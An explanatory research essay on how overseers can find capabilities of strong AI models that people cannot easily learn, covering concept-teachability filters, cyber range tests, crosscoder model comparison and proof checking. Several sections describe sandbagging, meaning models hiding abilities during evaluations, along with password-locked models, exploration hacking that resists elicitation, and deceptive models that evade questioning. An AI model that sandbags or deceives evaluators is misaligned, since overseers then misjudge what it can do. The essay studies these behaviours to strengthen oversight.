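Records of human play have a survivorship problem because they show the machine ideas people adopted but not the ones they ignored. If Go programs introduced 100 new ideas and people adopted 20 of them, the human games and the measured improvement would be the same as if the programs had introduced 1,000 ideas and people had adopted the same 20.

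Elo ratings roughly indicate how much Go knowledge people may still lack. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human player has ever exceeded 3,900 Elo, while AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, reached 5,185. Under the usual Elo formula, a player 1,285 points behind would win about one game in 1,600. But some of that gap comes from computing power, and nobody knows how much comes from knowledge that people could learn.

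The ideas missing from human play may still be learnable. Players may never have noticed them, or may have had good reasons not to use them. Schut and colleagues point out that AlphaZero tries to play optimally, whereas people can win by exploiting an opponent's limited strength, time or energy. A plan that is best against a perfect opponent may therefore be impractical in a tournament.

Researchers could avoid the survivorship problem by listing recurring ideas in a program's games before looking at any human games, then checking which ones people later adopted. Volunteers could then study the ideas that nobody had adopted. If they learned an idea easily, people had probably overlooked it or chosen not to use it. If they failed even with good lessons, the idea would be more likely to be too hard for people to learn.

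### Learning through conversation

Go programs can show players their calculations but can't discuss them. A commenter on *how go players disempower themselves to ai*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that the programs' great strength makes them worse partners for reviewing a game. The grandmasters in the chess trial also had to learn from fixed lines of play. Schut and colleagues suggest that future players might instead try their own moves and see how AlphaZero responds.

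Kim and colleagues propose agentic interpretability, in which a language model explains itself in conversation, as a tutor would. The model would take the initiative, and the user would gradually learn how the model works.

Researchers have imagined a version of AlphaZero, based on a language model, that teaches a player who understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions. It would name a new concept, such as "super_chess_37", design puzzles around that player's difficulties and answer questions. If this worked, players might learn some concepts through conversation that they couldn't learn from a fixed lesson.

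Kim and colleagues suggest testing whether people understand a machine's concept by asking them to predict its value in new cases. A function f takes an input x and an output y and returns that value, c. For example, c could record whether the model would refuse a request, or whether a certain chess concept applies to a position. The person predicts c, and researchers compare the prediction with f(x, y). If researchers can't calculate f, they can instead measure a practical result, such as whether a chess player's rating rises.

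The test needs a balanced mix of cases. If a concept applies to only 5 of 100 positions, someone who always answers "no" will be right 95% of the time without understanding it. If it applies to 50 of them, the same strategy would score only 50%.

Predicting a machine's behavior is closer to what an overseer needs than sharing its skill. Someone might learn to predict when a machine will use a certain plan and still be unable to carry it out. The grandmaster trial scored players on their agreement with AlphaZero, which is a doubtful measure of good chess but a reasonable measure of how well a player can anticipate AlphaZero.

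The proposal has not been tested as a whole, and Kim and colleagues expect testing to be difficult. Each conversation depends on the person's replies, so it would be hard to repeat one or to compare two methods fairly. They suggest using language models in place of people during development, but it is again unclear whether a model's learning predicts a person's. Models also have little insight into why they behave as they do, so even an honest model may give a wrong explanation.

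Kim and colleagues doubt that conversation alone would expose a deceptive model, so they also propose "open-model surgery", in which researchers ask a model to explain what is happening while they change its internal workings, for instance by disabling a connection or amplifying a signal. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanations consistent with what the researchers can see inside it, and contradictions might give it away. But researchers would need to know roughly what the altered part does to check the model's explanations.

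## Finding capabilities without a weaker learner

Overseers can find out that a machine has a capability without learning it themselves. They can test for it, check the machine's results by other means, or compare the machine's internal features with those of a weaker model. All three methods can find knowledge that a teachability filter would reject, though they also have gaps.

### Testing for the capability itself

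A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which testers can measure hacking ability safely. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a new one, Zero Energy, which tests whether a model can find its own way into a company network. Earlier AISI ranges contained a deliberately planted weakness, but this one does not. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. These are the results:

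| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (older) | None | – | – |

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe the models as the public uses them. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended.

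Under those conditions, twelve successes in a row leave little doubt about the ability. A model that succeeded only 78% of the time would get all twelve right in about one in 20 sets of twelve attempts. AISI didn't have to know how the models would get in, or teach GPT-5.6 Sol to do the same. A teachability filter with GPT-5.6 Sol as its student might have kept or rejected the skills involved, depending on the lesson, but that wouldn't have changed the test result.

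Passing the test doesn't show how the capability works. The successes could come from one broad skill or many narrow ones, and the number of successes doesn't show which other networks would be at risk. A pass is still enough to act on. OpenAI rates both models' hacking ability as "Critical", and Constantin reports that AISI regards the test as support for that rating.

A failure is harder to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol may have lacked the ability, or just needed a different prompt or better tools. A model might also fail on purpose.

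### How completely training brings out hidden abilities

A model is sandbagging when it conceals an ability during an evaluation. To study this, researchers train password-locked models to do badly unless the prompt contains a password. The model's score with the password shows its true ability, so researchers can measure how much of the hidden ability a method recovers. If a model scores 90% with the password and 30% without it, a method that raises the second score to 87% has recovered 57 of the 60 hidden points, or 95%.

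In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested methods for detecting sandbagging in a contest between two teams. One team trained five models, two that sandbagged and three benign ones with distracting quirks, such as a habit of using double negatives. The other team had to find the sandbaggers. It classified only one of the five models correctly after studying their answers and internal activations, and only two once it could also train them.

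Training was much better at bringing out hidden abilities than at identifying which models were sandbagging. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored every sandbagging model's full performance. Benign models sometimes improved too, which made it hard to tell the two kinds apart. This matters less to an overseer who only wants to know what a model can do, because a benign model that improves after one demonstration had probably been underrated too.

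The demonstration had to come from the task on which the model was sandbagging, because training on other tasks did not work. An overseer who trains a model only on harmless tasks could therefore leave a dangerous ability hidden. In the contest, the demonstrations came from a stronger model. An overseer of the strongest model available would need another source, such as answers that people can verify but couldn't have found themselves.

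Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations, because the overseer only has to score the model's attempts. But it can reinforce a good attempt only if the model makes one. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) finds that models trained to follow particular strategies for underperforming can resist this kind of elicitation.

A newer method changes the model's activations instead of its parameters. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, look for a direction v, of length 1, that separates a model's activations when it answers honestly from its activations when it sandbags. They then replace the activations h with

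h − (h·v)v + t\*v.

This replaces the activations' component along v with t\*, the typical honest value. In one small Qwen model, the value along v was −28 when the ability was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the inserted value reached roughly +31, about 61% of the way from the locked value to the unlocked one, and then rose steeply. Setting the value to zero goes 29% of the way and recovered 26% of the accuracy gap.

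Inserting the honest value at a few well-chosen layers recovered 94–101% of the gap on eleven password-locked models, about as much as fine-tuning did. On three models that other researchers released, it recovered 99%, 94% and 44%. It failed on models trained with circuit-breaking, which disrupts the internal signals each time the model runs.

Le and colleagues needed only two to five pairs of honest and sandbagging examples to find a usable direction. A direction found with school science questions also unlocked hazardous knowledge. However, the overseer must have seen the model answer honestly at least a few times. A direction found for one way of inducing sandbagging also did not work for another.

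Elicitation recovers nearly all the hidden capability in many models that researchers locked themselves. Taylor and colleagues warn that these password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag because of their own goals. A real model also has no password, so nobody knows how much capability was hidden before elicitation or how much still is.

### Accepting a result before anyone learns the idea

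People can check some of a machine's work without testing the machine. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, October 2026). About 45% of the papers came with proofs that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026).

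Lean is a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a program can verify it. The program accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions and earlier results. A proof can pass even if it is inelegant or no one can follow it.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem. To prove that there are infinitely many primes, a correct formal statement is that for every number n, there is a prime larger than n. If someone instead wrote that for some number n there is a prime larger than n, Lean would accept a one-line proof that the prime 2 is larger than 1, and the real theorem would remain unproved. But checking a statement is usually far less work than understanding a long proof of it.

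A proof checker lets mathematicians accept a result and build on it before anyone has learned the idea behind it. It removes only false ideas, whereas a teachability filter also removes difficult ones, since it accepts only what the weaker learner can learn. Checking proofs first would also help teaching, because a student who struggles with a checked proof isn't wasting time on a mistake.

People may also learn the idea afterwards. In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which refutes two standard assumptions in theoretical computer science. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. Simple methods take about n² steps, and researchers had assumed that no method could lower the exponent below 2. The new algorithm lowers it to 1.9992. For a list of a million numbers, that saves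 only about 1% of the steps, ignoring constant factors, but many other results had relied on the assumption. The second assumption was that the exponent for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network could not fall below 3, and the paper lowers it to 2.9995.

An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two researchers then simplified and strengthened it, so they evidently understood it. A single case can't show how often this is possible, especially since both researchers were specialists in the subject, but it suggests that a hard machine-written argument may become easier to teach once experts have worked on it. A filter that tests only the original version could therefore reject an idea too soon.

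Proof checking works only where there is a precise standard of correctness, so it can't verify that an essay is persuasive or that a business plan is sound. More than half of the OpenAI manuscripts came without checkable proofs, so their acceptance depended on human readers. Even a correct proof reveals little about how the model found it or what else the model could prove.

### How a crosscoder compares two models

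Tests and proofs both start from a task that somebody has chosen. Model comparison starts from the models' internal activations, so it may reveal differences that nobody thought to look for. Its main tool is the crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024 as an extension of the sparse autoencoder. It works as follows:

1. Researchers run the same text through models A and B and record the activations of both.
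2. An encoder turns the two sets of activations into one shared list of features, each with a strength. Most strengths are zero for any given piece of text.
3. Two decoders use this list to rebuild the activations, one for each model. Every feature has its own direction in each model, d_A and d_B.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoders until the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, while keeping few features active at once.
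5. Researchers compare the lengths of each feature's two directions. If d_A has shrunk to almost nothing, the feature apparently plays no part in model A.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, summarise the comparison with the score

½ × (1 + (‖d_B‖ − ‖d_A‖) / max(‖d_A‖, ‖d_B‖)),

where ‖d‖ is the length of a direction. Lengths of 2 and 2 give 0.5, which means the models share the feature. Lengths of 0 in A and 2 in B give 1. The researchers count a feature as exclusive to B from 0.9 upwards, so if its length in B is 2, its length in A can be at most 0.4.

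If A is the weaker model, this search selects for what A lacks. The AlphaZero filter similarly began by looking for a student that lacked the concept, but it kept the concept only if the student could learn it. A crosscoder has no learnability requirement, so it could keep knowledge far beyond the weaker model.

### False exclusive features

Many features that seemed exclusive to one model in early work were present in both. Minder and colleagues compared Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, before and after its training as a chat assistant. The original type of crosscoder marked 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat version, but most of them were also present in the base model.

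The original crosscoder keeps its feature list short by adding a penalty for each active feature, equal to the feature's strength times the combined length of its two directions. This penalty causes two kinds of error. The first, called complete shrinkage, occurs when the penalty erases a feature from the model that uses it less. Suppose a feature has a true length of 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model. Dropping it from the base model adds a squared error of 0.4² = 0.16, while keeping it in full adds a penalty of 0.4. Training therefore drops it, and the score rises from 0.8 to 1.

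The second error is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents one shared concept with two features. It might have one feature for jokes in the chat model and another for jokes in the base model. The penalty depends on the total length of the directions, so it is no higher for two separate features than for a single shared one. Minder and colleagues found such pairs that pointed in exactly the same direction, though each feature appeared to be exclusive to one model.

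They corrected the problem with a different rule for choosing features, called BatchTopK. It has no penalty on length and allows only a fixed number of active features, averaging about 100 at a time in these experiments. Erasing a weak feature therefore no longer reduces a penalty, and describing a concept twice uses two of the available places. They also developed a check called latent scaling, which measures how much of the base model's activations an apparently exclusive feature can explain. The result is near 0 for a feature that is really exclusive and near 1 for one that both models share equally.

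A further test measured whether the features affect behaviour. The researchers added features from the chat model to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the real chat model's. For the first nine words or word pieces of a response, the half of the BatchTopK features that looked most exclusive closed 50% of the distance, while the other half closed 6%. With the original crosscoder, features that looked more exclusive closed no more of the distance than those that looked less exclusive.

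Together, all the features closed only 78% of the distance for the start of a response and 59% for full responses. The crosscoder failed to reconstruct the rest of the relevant activity, so it too has a kind of rejected set.

### Model comparison in 2026

A crosscoder can also make the opposite error and treat a real difference as shared. Training tends to favour features that both models use frequently over rare features that only one model has, because shared, frequent features do most to reduce the rebuilding error. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) reports that the standard version overestimates how much two models share when their activations differ substantially. This matters because an overseer might expect to find the most machine-unique knowledge by comparing very different models.

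Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, address this by reserving some features for each model in advance. They first tested this method on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of two simulated models. It found more of these exclusive concepts than earlier versions did, but generally raised more false alarms. They consider this a good tradeoff for safety audits, because missing an important feature is worse than flagging a harmless one. A teachability filter built for teaching instead accepts more missed features in exchange for fewer false alarms.

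They then compared real models from different developers. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, they found a feature that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text, a difference they hadn't known about. But most of the features that seemed exclusive to one model did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, and some of the meaningful ones appeared in only two or three of five training runs. They therefore recommend using crosscoders to screen for possible differences and verifying each one by other means.

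Jiralerspong and Bricken also point out that when a feature is exclusive to one model, the concept may not be, because the other model may represent it differently. An overseer who finds an exclusive feature therefore can't conclude that the weaker model lacks the concept, let alone that it couldn't learn it.

Differences between a model and a lightly retrained copy are also hard to find because they are small. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) train the crosscoder to predict both the two models' activations and the difference between them, using only features not marked as shared for the difference. They tested it on ten models, each trained to have a particular quirk, such as treating a false claim as true or keeping a word secret. It found a quirk-related feature that passed their checks in all ten models, compared with six for an earlier variant. When they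 compared two identical models, every score stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not report false differences.

Kassem and colleagues then amplified the new features in the original models, which had never had the extra training. These models often began to show the same quirks. For some features linked to harmful advice, the researchers conclude that the ability was already present but normally inactive. The evidence is ambiguous, because adding a direction from outside may supply new information as well as activate what is already there. In one case, the original model began to endorse a false claim about baking that it is unlikely to have known, since researchers had invented it for the retrained copy. If an ability is dormant in the weaker model, though, a little teaching might be enough to activate it, and a crosscoder could mark that ability as exclusive to the stronger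 model even though it would easily pass a teachability filter.

For a filter like AlphaZero's, in which the student is an earlier checkpoint, the closest comparison is Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*. They trained crosscoders on checkpoints of the same language model and measured when each feature became important for grammar. To do so, they estimated how much the model's preference for the correct word over a wrong one would change if they removed the feature. The relative importance of a feature at the later of two checkpoints is

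|E₂| / (|E₁| + |E₂|),

where E₁ and E₂ are the effects of removing it at the earlier and later checkpoints. If removal changes the preference by 0.1 at the earlier checkpoint and 0.9 at the later one, the result is 0.9. In a model with 1 billion parameters, one feature that detects prepositions had 99% of its importance at the last of three checkpoints. Such a measure can identify knowledge that a model gained late in training, whether or not an earlier checkpoint could learn it from a lesson.

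### A proposed audit of the rejected set

Researchers could combine these methods to check whether a teachability filter hides important capabilities. They would follow the general plan of screening and verifying that Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend, but apply it to the concepts the filter discarded.

Researchers would begin by removing duplicates and drawing random samples of the rejected concepts and, for comparison, the accepted ones. The rejected sample has to be fairly large. In the AlphaZero work, the teachability stage rejected 976 concepts for every 24 it kept. If researchers examined 100 rejected concepts and found none that were real but too hard, they could be 95% confident that the share of such concepts was below about 3%. But 3% of 976 is 29, which is more than the 24 kept, so the filter might still have removed more genuine knowledge than it kept. To rule that out, they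 would need to examine about 120 rejected concepts and find none that were real but too hard.

The next step is to test whether each concept affects the strong model's behaviour. Researchers would weaken the concept in some runs and amplify it in others, and compare the effects with those of random directions of the same size. Amplifying matters because weakening a dormant ability would change nothing. Concepts that have no more effect than random directions are probably noise, and researchers could set them aside before the teaching stage, which takes more resources.

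They would then retry the remaining concepts with several students and several kinds of lesson. The students should include the original one, later checkpoints, and an unrelated network of similar strength, since a checkpoint may find it unusually easy to copy its own later version. The lessons should vary in length and in the choice of examples, and some should teach related concepts first. Random lessons would again serve as a control. The results would help to explain the original rejections:

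| Result of the retry | Likely reason for the rejection |
|---|---|
| A student already uses the concept before the lesson | It was not new to that student |
| The original student learns it from a longer or better lesson | The first lesson was inadequate |
| Only a more advanced student learns it | It was too hard for the original student |
| No student learns it, but it strongly affects the strong model | It is beyond all the students, or every lesson was poor |

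Some accepted concepts should go through the same retries. If many of them fail with a fresh student, the filter's decisions depend heavily on the particular student or on luck.

Finally, researchers would compare how important the rejected and accepted concepts are. They could remove each concept from the strong model and measure how far its score on a direct capability test falls. For a chess program, this could be the loss in Elo points. For an overseer, a better measure might be the fall in the success rate on a test of a dangerous ability. Researchers should choose the measure before they see the results, and anyone judging a concept's importance should not know whether the filter accepted it.

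Suppose the audit found that 10% of the rejected concepts were real but too hard, and that 25% of these were important, compared with 10% of the accepted ones. For every 1,000 candidates, the filter would have kept about 2 important concepts and rejected 24, and kept about 22 less important ones and rejected 73. It would have passed 9% of the important concepts and 23% of the others, clear evidence that it disproportionately rejected important ones.

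Researchers should also audit concepts whose status they already know. They could add random vectors to the rejected set to see whether the audit identifies them as noise. They could also use ideas from computer-checked proofs, which are certainly not mistakes, and test whether a filter keeps the harder ones less often.

The audit would also miss any concepts that the extraction method never found. To estimate how many there are, researchers could train known abilities into a model, hide some of them behind passwords, and count how many appear among the candidates.
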